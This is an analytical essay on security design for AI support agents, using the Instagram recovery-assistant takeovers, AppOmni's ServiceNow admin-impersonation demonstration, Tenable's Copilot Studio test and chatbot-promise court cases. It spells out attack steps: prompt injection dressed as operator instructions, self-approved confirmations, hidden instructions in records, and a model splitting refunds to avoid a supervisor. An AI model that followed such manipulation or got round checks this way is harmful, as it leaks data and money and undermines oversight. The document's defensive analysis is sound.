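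|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk lamp, $60, 12 days old | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reading lamp, $40, 45 days old | Yes | No, too late | No | No | Yes |
| Chandelier, $450, 10 days old | Yes | No, a supervisor has not approved it | No | No | Yes |
| Wall lamp, $80, already refunded | Yes | No, one request per order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stranger's table lamp, $90, 5 days old | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

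Only the desk lamp is in both U and R. With the most careful connection, the gap contains the wall lamp, worth $80, because the one-request rule was never on the server. Using the exempt service account adds the stranger's lamp and brings the gap to $170. If the tool calls the payment function directly, the gap contains every order except the desk lamp, or $660. In a shop with 10,000 orders, a direct call would put 9,999 refunds in the gap, and more if the function accepts any amount.

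The stranger's lamp is in the gap because it is outside U, which makes it a case of borrowed authority. The other three are outside R, so correcting the assistant's identity does not remove them from the gap. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* explains that when an application acts on a user's behalf, its effective permission is the intersection of what the user may do and what the application may do. That keeps A inside U. The wall lamp stays in the gap because the customer has a right to her own order, but the shop has already paid her.

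R also changes as people use the system. Once the assistant refunds the desk lamp, the rules no longer allow a refund for it, but the tool can still issue one. The gap then grows from $80 to $140, even in the most careful version. A developer who measures the gap only on launch day will miss this increase.

The formula does not cover every kind of harm. Hidden text in a product review might lead the assistant to cancel the customer's own order without her asking. She has the right to cancel it and the rules allow it, so the action is outside the gap. Siu and colleagues handle such cases with a separate requirement that each action serve the task the user set. This requirement is much harder to check in ordinary code than who owns an order.

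### Would a more capable model close the gap?

Stack Overflow's claim that a more capable model would not have saved the Instagram accounts rests on an argument with four premises.

1. Whether the shop should pay depends on who is asking and what the records show, and people with different rights can ask in the same words.
2. The model gets these facts only from the text that reaches it. It cannot deduce from a well-written message that the writer owns the order.
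3. The credential and the code behind the tool determine which calls succeed. Replacing the model changes neither.
4. The person who wants the refund writes part of the text that the model reads, and no one can guarantee that a model will follow its instructions whatever that text contains.

Therefore a more capable model may make fewer of the calls in the gap, but any that it does make will still succeed.

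The third premise nearly proves this alone, and a critic could fairly call it true by definition, because the gap includes any call the tool can make, however rarely it happens. The other premises are meant to show that some of those calls are likely to occur.

The second is the easiest to attack, because a capable model would usually turn down the second request for the wall lamp if developers gave it the customer's verified identity and a list of her past refunds. But a developer who has both facts can also compare them in a line or two of code, which will give the same answer every time. It is hard to see why the shop would leave that comparison to the model alone.

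The fourth has support even from OpenAI, which sells these models and so has some reason to deny it. Fortune (2025) quotes the company as writing that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an NCSC article by David C, calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", unlike the classical kind, which engineers can repair. Surapani and colleagues add that training makes a model propose fewer unauthorized actions but produces no record of a policy decision for an auditor to examine. They would keep the model as a first filter and put the binding decision in software outside it.

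A better model would probably notice more suspicious requests, as a good employee does. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) predicts that a maximally intelligent model will resist social engineering better than a human agent can, and Mellafe Zuvic found that flagship models attempted unauthorized calls about a third as often as cheaper ones. A good model might well have done better than the help-desk worker in Clorox's complaint.

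But the objection mainly concerns the persuaded model, where somebody has to talk the assistant out of a rule and may reveal his intent by trying. When a check is missing, the request is often ordinary. A thief who wants a new delivery address writes much the same message as a customer who has moved house. A very good model might flag a chandelier going to another country, so the objection has some force here too, but that would be a guess.

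It helps even less with borrowed authority. Hardy in effect considered this approach when he asked whether the compiler should recognize the billing file by name. A modern model would probably guess that a file with "BILL" in its name was important. But without knowing whose rights it was using, it would either overwrite the file for the wrong person or refuse an accountant who was entitled to change it.

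OpenAI, too, relies on more than better models. It expects customers to mislead human and AI support agents some of the time, and describes deterministic systems around the agent that cap the refunds a customer can receive. It also concedes that using the most intelligent model is not always feasible or cost-effective, and a shop that answers thousands of questions about lamps will be tempted to use a cheaper one.

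David C recommends judging the danger of an assistant by the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to its tools. This turns the plain-script test into a rule for designers. If the shop connects its refund tool directly to the payment function, the worst case is a refund on every order in the database, whichever model the shop buys.

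## Proof of identity: account recovery and provisioning

A refund assistant can take the customer's identity from her login session. **Account recovery** helps people who can't log in, so the system has to identify them from whatever evidence they can offer. If it mistakes a stranger for the customer, the stranger becomes the principal and passes every later check. In the worst case, an attacker could use a recovery tool to do anything that any account holder can do. **Provisioning**, which means creating accounts and giving them rights, is similarly dangerous because a mistake can create a new administrator.

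In the spring of 2026, attackers used a flaw in Instagram's recovery system to take over accounts. The previous autumn, a researcher had found a related flaw at ServiceNow, whose software large companies use to run IT help desks and other internal services.

### Meta's support assistant

Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, began testing an AI support assistant on Facebook in December 2025. According to Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), the company had also changed account recovery by improving its recognition of the devices and places people usually log in from and adding an optional selfie video as proof of identity.

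Instagram's users had reason to want better support. Krebs on Security (2026), journalist Brian Krebs's site, quotes another security blog's complaint that recovering a valuable account could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system.

On March 19, 2026, Meta began rolling the assistant out widely on Facebook and Instagram (Meta, 2026). Meta said the assistant would resolve account problems "from start to finish" and typically respond in under five seconds. It could already reset passwords and change profile settings for Facebook users, and Instagram users would get such features later. Meta had also started offering it to people locked out of either service, beginning with selected cases in the United States and Canada. The attackers probably used this help for locked-out users, because it matches Meta's later description of the flawed tool.

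In the same announcement, Meta described an AI system that had stopped an account takeover by noticing a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. Each of these looks harmless to a human reviewer on its own, but together they suggest that someone has stolen the account. Meta therefore knew the signs of a takeover, but its own recovery tool would soon help strangers change account passwords.

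### The takeovers

The best evidence about the cause is Meta's June 5 notice to state attorneys general. The letter to Nebraska, *Incident Notification* (2026), explains that a locked-out user could ask the tool, which Meta calls High Touch Support, to email a password reset link. The system should have rejected the request unless the email address was already on the account. It did not check this properly, so a stranger could name somebody else's account, supply his own address and receive the link.

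Krebs on Security describes a video by pro-Iranian hackers that shows the same thing from the attacker's side. The attacker disguised his location to appear near the owner's home town and asked the assistant to attach a new email address to the account. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the code let him reset the password. Meta's description differs slightly, in that it mentions a link instead of a code and doesn't mention attaching an address. In both descriptions, the attacker received a code or link that only the owner should have received.

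The one-time code established only that the attacker could read his own email. In CPO Magazine's *Hackers Hijacked Instagram Accounts by Tricking Meta AI Support Chatbot*, Dan Moore of the identity-software company FusionAuth said that the bot "verified nothing about who was asking".

404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reported that the accounts defaced or stolen around this time included those of Barack Obama's White House, the cosmetics chain Sephora and the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force. Meta confirms that someone hacked the White House account but disputes that they used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Many of the attackers wanted short usernames, which collectors buy. Stealing these used to take more skill or better connections. For instance, thieves bribed phone company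 employees to redirect the owner's number.

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists April 17 as the date of the breach and May 31 as the date Meta discovered it, 44 days later. It lists 20,225 affected people, 30 of them in Maine. Other sources give different durations. Techdirt's *Meta Admits Its ‘AI’ Helped Hackers Compromise 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (2026) describes a three-week spree, while Tangermann's *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (2026) relays messages between hackers claiming that the flaw was several months old. The Maine dates are more reliable because Meta's lawyer submitted them. The hackers' claim is also hard to reconcile with the fact that Meta started offering the tool to locked-out users around March, unless the faulty code was older than the tool.

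The listing does not specify whether the 20,225 people were all in the United States, but Meta's figures for two states can be used to estimate the US share roughly. Maine and Nebraska have about 3.4 million residents combined, and Meta counted 30 affected users in one and 37 in the other, or about 20 per million. At that rate, the whole country would have about 6,700 affected users, a third of the total. Either the total includes many people abroad or other states had much higher rates. The first seems more likely, but two small states are a small sample, and thieves looking for short usernames do not choose victims at random.

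A successful attacker could read the owner's direct messages, date of birth and contact details, and reach linked accounts. Meta told Nebraska that it did not know what personal information, if any, the attackers had accessed.

On the day it discovered the problem, Meta disabled the tool and cancelled the reset links that the faulty route had produced. It then required a security checkpoint before anyone could use a possibly affected account, and told the owners to set new passwords. It promised to repair the address check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery routes on its other platforms. According to the Maine listing, Meta notified users on June 19 and offered no identity-theft protection.

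### "Functioned as intended"

Meta says the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". It attributes the takeovers to a bug in "a separate code path", which failed to check that the email addresses matched. Techdirt argues instead that Meta rushed unfinished software to market and neglected basic testing. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher whom Krebs interviewed, compares chatbots to human support employees, who are eager to help and vulnerable to persuasion.

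Meta is probably right about the mechanism, which in the previous section's terms was a missing check. The attackers made a plain request, and it worked on one account after another. If they had needed to persuade the model to break a rule, we would expect reports of refusals, elaborate stories and attackers trading the wordings that worked best.

The phrase "the tool itself" is less convincing. Meta is treating the conversation as the tool and the code that sends the reset link as something separate. To a user they are one service, which gave strangers access to other people's accounts. The distinction helps an engineer find the fault, but the product still didn't behave as intended.

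Meta's explanation also leaves out how the fault reached the public and why it lasted. A tester could have found it by requesting a reset of a test account and supplying an address that was not on the account. Either nobody at Meta tried this before launch, or somebody did and a later change broke the check. The letter does not give the date the bug first appeared, and the four weeks between the March rollout and the first recorded takeover fit both possibilities. Techdirt's inference is fair, though it offers no inside knowledge of Meta's testing. Even if the bug appeared after launch, Meta could have run the same test every day.

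Meta writes in the letter that disabling the assistant removed the vulnerable code path from production. If the ordinary recovery form had used the same faulty code, that code would still have been in production after the assistant was switched off. So the form probably had its own check or used other code, and the assistant gave people a second route without that check.

### What the ordinary form required

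This is only an inference, because Meta's statements don't specify what the ordinary recovery form required in the spring of 2026. The December announcement mentions familiar devices, simpler verification and the optional selfie video, but not which of these a locked-out user needed. The letters show what Meta intended the assistant's system to check, but not what the legacy path checked, so the takeovers don't strictly prove that the assistant lacked control parity with the legacy path.

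The Next Web asserts, without giving a source, that a support agent would have verified the caller's identity before changing an email address. Clorox's complaint about its help desk is a reason to doubt that agents generally do this. A human agent may also be the wrong comparison for Instagram, where much of the older support was automated. 404 Media reports that people whose accounts had been stolen found no way to reach a human.

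A stricter address check can lock out legitimate users. Suppose an Instagram user signed up with a university email address that stopped working when she graduated. If the system sends reset links only to that address, she can't recover her account. But if it sends them to any new address on request, a thief could take over the account. The company needs other evidence from her, such as a familiar device or a selfie video that matches her photographs. It might also delay the reset and send a warning to the old address. A chat assistant can explain these steps and collect the evidence, but the code that sends the link has to require that evidence regardless of how the assistant assesses her story.

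### Conflicting reports

The sources disagree on whether two-factor authentication protected people. Meta told Nebraska that an attacker who had reset a password could log in only if the owner had not enabled two-factor authentication, but Tangermann reports that changing the email address let hackers complete the second step. In Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked*, the software researcher Jane Manchun Wong says that attackers took a secondary account with two-factor authentication turned on, and some other victims made similar claims.

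The second factor probably did protect most people. The hackers who published the video said their method failed on accounts that had one, and they would have had reason to boast if it had worked. Some of the contrary reports may describe password resets rather than break-ins. According to Meta, an attacker could still reset a protected account's password but couldn't log in, so an owner who found her password changed might reasonably conclude that someone had broken in. That would explain the unexpected password change on Wong's main account, but not the loss of the secondary one, which could have been an exception or the result of a different attack.

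Meta's count can't show whether attackers got past two-factor authentication, because Meta included only users who did not have it.

The true number of takeovers is probably somewhat below Meta's count of 20,225, unless Meta's criteria missed many. Meta counted users whose passwords the tool had reset, who had no second factor and whose accounts a stranger had probably entered. Some of them may have been owners who forgot their passwords and used the tool as Meta intended. Meta described its Nebraska figure as an upper bound, and SecurityWeek explains that the same reasoning applies to the total. Techdirt and this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* nevertheless both write that Meta notified "at least" 20,225 people that their accounts had been compromised.

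It is less clear when the takeovers stopped. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said on Monday, June 1, that the company had already fixed the problem. The next day more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the hackers' Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked. Android Authority repeats a claim from one channel that Meta had only removed a "Get Support" button and left the service behind it running. If so, Meta was relying on a missing button as a control during the emergency.

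Nobody has confirmed that the method still worked after the fix, and Meta says in its letter that it disabled the tool on May 31. The later reports may have more ordinary explanations. Meta was cancelling links, demanding new passwords and sending people through checkpoints that week, which can look a lot like a hack to an account's owner. Thieves may also have been using accounts they had taken earlier. The people who said the method still worked were partly in the business of selling stolen usernames, so their claims are weak evidence. But the Maine listing gives no end date, and Meta's letter to Nebraska does not address the later reports, so some takeovers after the announced fix remain possible.

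Little news of the case has come out since June, and Meta does not appear to have announced a relaunch of the recovery tool. Meta's product page for the support assistant lists help with regaining access to an account, but the page is undated and does not show whether the disabled tool has returned.

I know of no prominent lawsuit over the takeovers, although one may exist. Such a suit may be hard to win. In January 2026 a federal judge dismissed an earlier, separate suit over hacked Facebook accounts because the users had not identified any promise in Meta's terms of service that the company had broken (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Defeats Claims in Hacked Facebook Account Class Lawsuit*, 2026). The judge let them amend their complaint.

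### The flaw at ServiceNow

ServiceNow's older chatbot, Virtual Agent, determines what a message is about and matches it to a "topic", a workflow that a developer has written for one task, such as filing a support ticket. In *Agentic AI security vulnerability*, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni, who discovered the flaw, explains that the chatbot can follow only the paths the developer laid out.

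Employees can also use the chatbot from outside programs such as Slack or Microsoft Teams. ServiceNow then needs to verify that the message comes from an approved program and identify the employee who wrote it. The program proves its identity with a shared secret, effectively a password between two pieces of software. To identify the employee, ServiceNow offers a feature called auto-linking, which matches the person in Slack to an account in ServiceNow.

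When ServiceNow introduced AI agents, it added connections that let other companies' agents talk to its own. It gave these connections the same secret at every customer, so anyone who learned it could send messages to the chatbot at any company where the connections were active. It also let auto-linking identify users by email address alone. A stranger who had the secret and knew an administrator's email address could therefore act as that administrator without a password or second factor.

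This would have done limited harm if the chatbot had run only fixed scripts, and Costello describes the risk from the two mistakes alone as "relatively minimal". A stranger could pose as a manager and ask a human support worker to set up an account for a contractor, but he would never see the worker's questions, because replies went to a destination that ServiceNow's customer had configured in advance.

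The flaw became critical because ServiceNow supplied its customers with an example agent that could create a record in any table of the database, including those that store users and the roles that give them their rights. In a demonstration, Costello impersonated an administrator and had the agent create a new user with the administrator role. He then set a password for the new account through ServiceNow's ordinary "Forgot Password?" page and logged in. The legacy recovery path may have worked as designed, because the email address on the account was his.

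(Both mistakes arrived with the AI agents product, so ServiceNow's customers had not been living with a harmless old flaw that suddenly became dangerous. Costello is comparing what the same weakness allows with scripts and with agents.)

ServiceNow had put a login on the interface it built for outside agents, but this did not stop him. That interface only reformatted each request and put it in the same queue that the chatbot used, and a stranger could reach the queue through the chatbot's own interface without an account. MITRE has warned about this kind of alternate route since 2006.

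Costello also found that any active agent would run if the user calling it had the necessary permissions. Customers had generally believed that an agent could run only after someone deployed it to a particular channel.

The agent asked for confirmation before it created each record, because ServiceNow had set it to work under supervision. Costello could not see the request, but he waited a few seconds and sent an approval anyway, and the agent accepted it. Stack Overflow's objection to confirmations that arrive through the conversation is hard to dispute here, since the attacker approved the action himself without seeing the request.

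The agent acted with the rights of the user who had apparently called it, which is normally safer than acting with borrowed authority. The permission checks ran and correctly applied the rule that an administrator may create other administrators. Even if a company sends every tool call through its old rules under the user's identity, those checks work only if it has identified the user correctly.

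### ServiceNow's account and the question of exploitation

Costello reported the flaw on October 23, 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it on October 30 by replacing the secret and removing the example agent. MITRE's public record, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), followed on January 12.

ServiceNow rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity but described it in milder terms than AppOmni did. TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* quotes the company's advisory, which warned that a stranger could impersonate a user and perform the operations that user "is entitled to perform". The advisory's description does not focus on agents or new administrators, but it is compatible with AppOmni's account because administrators are entitled to create other administrators. AppOmni calls the flaw the most severe AI-driven vulnerability discovered up to that time. It also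 sells a product that protects ServiceNow's agents, so some of that language is advertising, but its demonstration does not depend on that claim.

ServiceNow said it had no evidence of exploitation before the fix, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*. An assessment attached to the record in GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420* also lists exploitation as "none".

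Costello told TechInformed that ServiceNow's conversation logs do not show whether someone had impersonated the user who started a conversation. An investigator would have to notice other clues, such as an administrator's request coming from an unfamiliar internet address or the new account having an email address outside the company. TechInformed points out that the American standards agency NIST, in its catalogue of security controls, asks for evidence strong enough that neither a person nor a process acting for a person can falsely deny an action. At a company with this flaw, an investigator relying on the logs could have blamed an innocent administrator.

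Costello considers ServiceNow's repairs too narrow, because customers can build equally powerful agents and equally careless connections themselves. He recommends that customers require a second factor whenever someone links an outside identity to an account, review new agents before deployment and switch off unused ones. He warns that choosing the stricter linking option in ServiceNow's settings is not enough, because the linking script must also contain the code to run the challenge. An administrator could select the option and wrongly believe that the control is in place.

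A second factor would not have helped against another attack that AppOmni tested on ServiceNow. An employee with few rights hid instructions in a record, and a more privileged colleague's agent later read them and used other agents to carry them out. The colleague had logged in properly, and the system had identified them correctly. ServiceNow told the researchers that the behaviour behind the attack was intentional, and clarified its documentation.

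### Two halves of an email check

At both companies, a claimed email address took the place of proof of identity. The Instagram attacker supplied his own address and pretended that it belonged with someone else's account, whereas an attacker targeting ServiceNow would have supplied the administrator's real address and pretended to be the administrator.

| | Instagram | ServiceNow |
|---|---|---|
| System confirmed that the address belonged to the account | No | Yes |
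| System confirmed that the requester could read mail at that address | Yes | No |
| System required a second factor | At login, if the owner had enabled one | No |

An email check must confirm that the address given is the one on the account and that the requester can read a code sent to it. ServiceNow made only the first check, and a code sent to the administrator's address would not have reached the attacker. Instagram made only the second, and would have refused the attacker's request if it had compared his address with the one on the account. Even when a company makes both checks, someone with access to the mailbox can pass them.

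Neither half requires any judgement from a language model. The safest version of Instagram's reset tool might not accept an email address as an input. The model would pass only the account name to the server, which would send the link to the address it already had. The worst an attacker could then do by persuading the model would be to fill the owner's inbox with reset links. People without access to their old address would need the slower route, which requires more evidence.

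NIST's Digital Identity Guidelines, revised in 2025, require both halves for recovery by emailed code. They apply to the online services of American federal agencies, so they did not bind Meta, though private companies often follow them voluntarily. The guidelines allow four kinds of recovery. The user can enter a code she saved earlier, a code the service sends her, or one she gets through a trusted contact she named in advance, or she can prove her identity again from the beginning.

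A service must send a code to an address that it has already validated for that user. The flawed Instagram tool would have violated this requirement on every takeover. An emailed code expires within 24 hours. For an account that normally needs two factors, NIST requires the user to supply two codes obtained in different ways, supply one code along with a factor she still has, or repeat the original identity proofing.

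ServiceNow's auto-linking was closer to a login than to account recovery, and NIST's rules are even stricter for logins. They do not allow emailed codes as a login factor, because a code sent by email does not show that the user holds a particular device. ServiceNow's connections did not require even an emailed code, so a stranger needed to know only the user's email address.

The guidelines also require the service to notify the account holder of every recovery. Clorox had a similar rule for its help desk, but nobody sent the emails. A notice does not prevent a takeover, but over more than 40 days and thousands of accounts, reports from even a small share of owners might have led Meta to the fault sooner. The service has to send the notice to the contact details that were on the account before the request, because a notice sent to the new address would reach only the attacker.

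## Limits on money: refunds, discounts and prices

A customer who has proved her identity can still get more money than the company owes her, so refund and booking systems also limit what people can do with their own orders.

### What a refund screen limits

Suppose the lamp shop's employees also have a refund screen. An employee can see an order's price but can't edit it. She ticks the items to refund, and the screen fills in the amount. If the parcel is still in the warehouse, she can cancel the order but not refund it. If the customer has already disputed the charge with the bank, the refund button is disabled, because the shop might otherwise pay the customer twice. For refunds above $200, the button sends the request to a supervisor.

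The refund screen controls which fields an employee can change, how much she can refund, how often, at what stage of the order, and whose approval she needs. Developers who build an assistant will probably remember the limit on the amount, since the refund policy mentions it. They can easily miss the limit on the stage of the order, because the screen enforces it by greying out a button, and few people think of that as a rule.

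In Britain, a customer's rights to a refund depend on the reason too: faulty goods are treated differently from a change of mind, and the shop's own terms may be more generous than the law in either case. The CMA tells businesses to check that an agent's decisions reflect the kind of request and any differences in time limits or amounts due. A form lets the customer pick a reason from a list, but a chat model has to infer it from a message like "it flickers, and I never really liked it". A wrong guess can deny her a refund that the law guarantees, and businesses that break consumer law risk fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

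### Tenable's travel agent

Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (December 2025) shows how much can depend on the list of editable fields. Researchers at the security company built a test travel-booking agent in Copilot Studio and connected it to a file of made-up customers and card numbers in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing product.

The agent could create, look up and update reservations. According to SecurityBrief UK, the agent's instructions required it to verify a customer's identity before sharing any information or changing a booking. When the researchers asked which tools it had, it refused to answer. They rephrased the question to look like instructions from the operator, and it listed all its tools. It later gave them other customers' card details and changed the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0.

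Tenable included the update tool so that customers could change details like their dates or the number of guests, but the tool's permission also covered the price field.

Tenable describes the attack as prompt injection, and the researchers did word their messages to manipulate the agent. But the identity rule had little bearing on the price change, because a customer who had proved her identity could have used the same permission to make her own trip free. A script with the agent's credential could presumably have changed the price too, so the main problem was a missing check on price changes.

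The test shows that the agent changed a record, not that a company would lose $1,000. A real travel company might already have charged the card, or might compare each booking with a price list before it issues tickets. Tenable also chose the weak design itself and sells a product for securing such agents. Still, the design is believable. Copilot Studio lets employees who aren't programmers build agents, and someone who wants to let customers change their dates may well give the agent permission to edit the whole record.

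Tenable recommends limiting an agent's write access to the fields it needs, even if that means splitting the company's data. The travel company could keep dates and guests in one file that the agent can edit, and prices in another that it can't.

That would stop the free trip but might create a smaller problem. If a customer extends her stay from two nights to five and nothing updates the price, she gets three nights free. A well-built booking page prevents this by recalculating the price on the server after every change. The agent's tool needs to do the same, using the dates the model supplies.

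### A refund in three parts

A limit on each request can fail even when the server enforces it correctly. Suppose a lamp shop customer orders three floor lamps at $190 each and asks for the full $570 back within the 30 days. The website accepts only one request per order, so she can't get more than $200 there without a supervisor's approval.

The assistant's refund tool is subject to the server rule, but the one-request limit existed only in the web page. If she uses the assistant to request refunds for three lamps, one at a time, each request passes because $190 is within the $200 cap. She receives 3 × $190 = $570 without any supervisor seeing the order.

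She may not be trying to cheat, since all three lamps could have arrived cracked. The model might even split the refund without being asked. If the server responds that a $570 refund needs a supervisor's approval, three smaller requests are an obvious way to finish the task.

Refusing any refund that would bring the total refunded above what the customer paid doesn't help here, because she paid $570.

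| Check on the server | First $190 | Second $190 | Third $190 | Paid without a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each request is at most $200 | Pays | Pays | Pays | $570 |
| Total refunds are at most the price of the order | Pays | Pays | Pays | $570 |
| One request per order | Pays | Refuses | Refuses | $190 |
| Total refunds above $200 need a supervisor | Pays | Supervisor | Supervisor | $190 |

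Either of the last two checks would catch the split. Moving the one-request rule to the server matches the old website most closely, but it turns away a customer whose second lamp breaks a week after the first. The cap on the total is probably better, because it sends her to a supervisor instead.

The shop still needs the price check for smaller orders. If the customer with the $60 desk lamp asks for a second refund, her total would be $120, which is under $200 but twice what she paid. Let **a** be the amount already refunded on an order, **r** the new request and **p** the price of the order. The server should pay automatically only if

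**a + r ≤ the smaller of $200 and p**

The limit for the floor lamps is $200, and the second request fails because $190 + $190 = $380. The limit for the desk lamp is $60. If an order contains several items, the server also has to compare refunds with the price of each item. Otherwise, a customer could get two refunds for a $60 lamp that was part of a $180 order.

A check on total refunds can still fail if the requests arrive together. A model can make several tool calls at once, and if the server looks up the amount already refunded for all three requests before it records any of them, it finds zero each time and pays $570. The server has to check the total, pay the refund and record the new total in one transaction that no other request can interrupt.

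None of this stops a customer from placing three separate $190 orders and returning them all. She could do the same on the website, so control parity doesn't require the shop to prevent it. The shop might still want to cap each customer's refunds, with a limit like the one OpenAI describes.

Discounts can add up in the same way. The shop's checkout page has one box for a discount code, so customers can use only one per order. If the assistant's tool applies codes one after another, three codes for 20% off reduce a $450 chandelier to $450 × 0.8³ = $230.40, which is almost half off. The server should therefore check the final price as well as each code. It should also tie codes to a customer or limit their use, because thousands of people can use a code that somebody posts online, whereas a refund goes back to one card.

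### Promises without payments

If an assistant promises a refund that the rules don't allow, the company may still owe the money even if its software correctly blocks the payment.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the airline issuing the ticket. The reply linked to a page on the airline's website with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two flights at the ordinary price and applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused.

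In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, he found, and customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (The tribunal seems to have made two mistakes of $10 in its addition, both against Moffatt. Its own figures for the fares and taxes give damages of $670.88.)

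The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it carelessly gave false information, and that Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on that information. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy, so the case is weak evidence about whether better terms would have protected the airline.

The other famous early case is mostly a joke. AI Incident Database's *Chevrolet of Watsonville* reports that in December 2023 a user got a California car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell a new Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. Futurism quotes the chatbot's reply: "That's a deal, and that's a legally binding offer – no takesies backsies." Futurism considers the offer not binding. Fullpath, which supplied the chatbot, shut it down on the dealer's site.

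A misrepresentation claim would have been little use to this customer, because it compensates people for losses from relying on a false statement, and he had lost nothing. But a contract could have entitled him to the car for $1. So the money at stake can depend heavily on whether a chatbot's promise creates a contract.

### Apparent authority

When a human employee makes an unauthorized promise, courts in common-law countries such as Britain, Canada and the United States can apply the doctrine of **apparent authority**. An employee has **actual authority** to do what the employer has permitted, and apparent authority when the employer's own conduct leads a customer to reasonably believe that the employee has permission. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that either kind is enough to create a contract between the customer and the business, as long as the customer knows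 which business the agent represents.

Suppose a lamp shop employee is allowed to give discounts of up to 10% but offers a customer 15%. He has no actual authority to do this, but the shop is probably bound by his offer because it put him behind the counter, customers often get 15% off lamps, and the customer can't see his instructions. If he sells her a $450 chandelier for $1, the shop probably isn't bound, because she should realize that no shop would allow that.

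The belief that an employee has authority must come from something the employer did, so an employee can't create authority just by claiming to have it. By the same reasoning, the Chevrolet chatbot's claim that its offer was "legally binding" would have no legal effect. Putting the chatbot on the dealer's website might support a belief that it could quote ordinary prices, but nothing the dealer did suggested that the dealer sold new cars for $1.

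It is uncertain whether courts will apply the doctrine to software. Hinojosa argues in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* that they should, because a business chooses the chatbot, gives it an official role and can monitor it, while a customer can't tell an authorized promise from an unauthorized one. Hinojosa adds that this requires no new law or legal personhood for AI. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) is less sure how established doctrines will adapt to AI agents.

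*Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) rejects Hinojosa's starting point, arguing that a chatbot is only a tool because a legal agent must consent to the role and a chatbot can't. The paper still concludes that the business is bound, because a business answers for its tools as it would for an agent. The choice between the two theories may therefore matter less than it seems for an ordinary shop promise. It could still matter for strange promises, because apparent authority protects only a customer who reasonably believes the agent has authority. If the tool's output is simply attributed to the business, the business would need some other way to avoid selling the $1 Tahoe, such as a rule that a customer can't accept an offer that is obviously a mistake.

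### Recent disputes

A Chinese court started from a similar premise and reached the opposite result. Li (2026), in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*, describes a user who asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university and got the location of its main campus wrong as a result. When he objected, the chatbot promised him 100,000 yuan if its answer was incorrect. It was, and he sued the developer for 9,999 yuan. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim. (Song and Wang date the ruling to December 2025, while Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, dates it to January 2026.)

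A Chinese newspaper report, 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), gives the court's four reasons for not treating the promise as the company's own:

1. An AI has no legal personality, so it can't be the company's messenger, agent or representative.
2. The company had not used the model to set or communicate its own commitments.
3. Social convention and business custom did not give the user enough reason to rely on a randomly generated promise.
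4. The company had never indicated that it would be bound by what the model generated.

The first reason would apply equally to a shop's assistant, but the second and third fit poorly. A shop uses its assistant to tell customers its terms, and customers are used to getting refunds from shops. This ruling therefore offers the lamp shop little reassurance, even in China.

German judges were stricter with a business that used a chatbot to talk to its own customers. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) summarizes a case in which a medical practice's chatbot falsely said its two doctors had specialist titles. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the operator responsible under unfair competition law, and would have done so even if it had given the chatbot only correct data. The case was about advertising, not a discount, and the court allowed an appeal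 to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

A promise may also be too vague to enforce. The Volokh Conspiracy (2024) reported an American case in which a man named Smith sued the newsletter company Substack because its chatbot had told him the company would respond to complaints. He invoked **promissory estoppel**, which can make a promise enforceable without a contract if someone has relied on it. The court rejected the claim because the chatbot had not specified how or when Substack would respond. A chatbot's offer of "20% off this order until Friday" would be much easier to enforce.

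Edelstein (2026), in *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3*, reports the clearest recent dispute about a price. Zach Giacomelli wanted to sell his BMW back to a Toronto dealership and negotiated by text with "Quinn", unaware that it was a chatbot. It offered him C$27,162.79, but a salesperson then called to say that the offer was a mistake and that the dealership would pay at most C$20,000. Because of an employee's miscommunication, the chatbot had treated the amount Giacomelli owed on the car as the amount the dealership was willing to pay.

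Lawyers could argue about whether the two sides had a contract. Giacomelli had made a slightly higher counteroffer, and *Is an AI Chatbot an OMVIC Salesperson?*, an article by the used-car dealers' association UCDA, points out that a counteroffer rejects the original offer. It adds that Ontario law requires a signed written contract. A lawyer consulted by CBC News thought it was still reasonable to believe there was an agreement, because the chatbot had arranged a meeting and written "let's lock it in today at 3:30". The dealers' association has an obvious interest, but its point about the counteroffer is ordinary contract law. The lawyer's view is stronger if the chatbot wrote that message after the counteroffer, since the message could then count as accepting the higher price.

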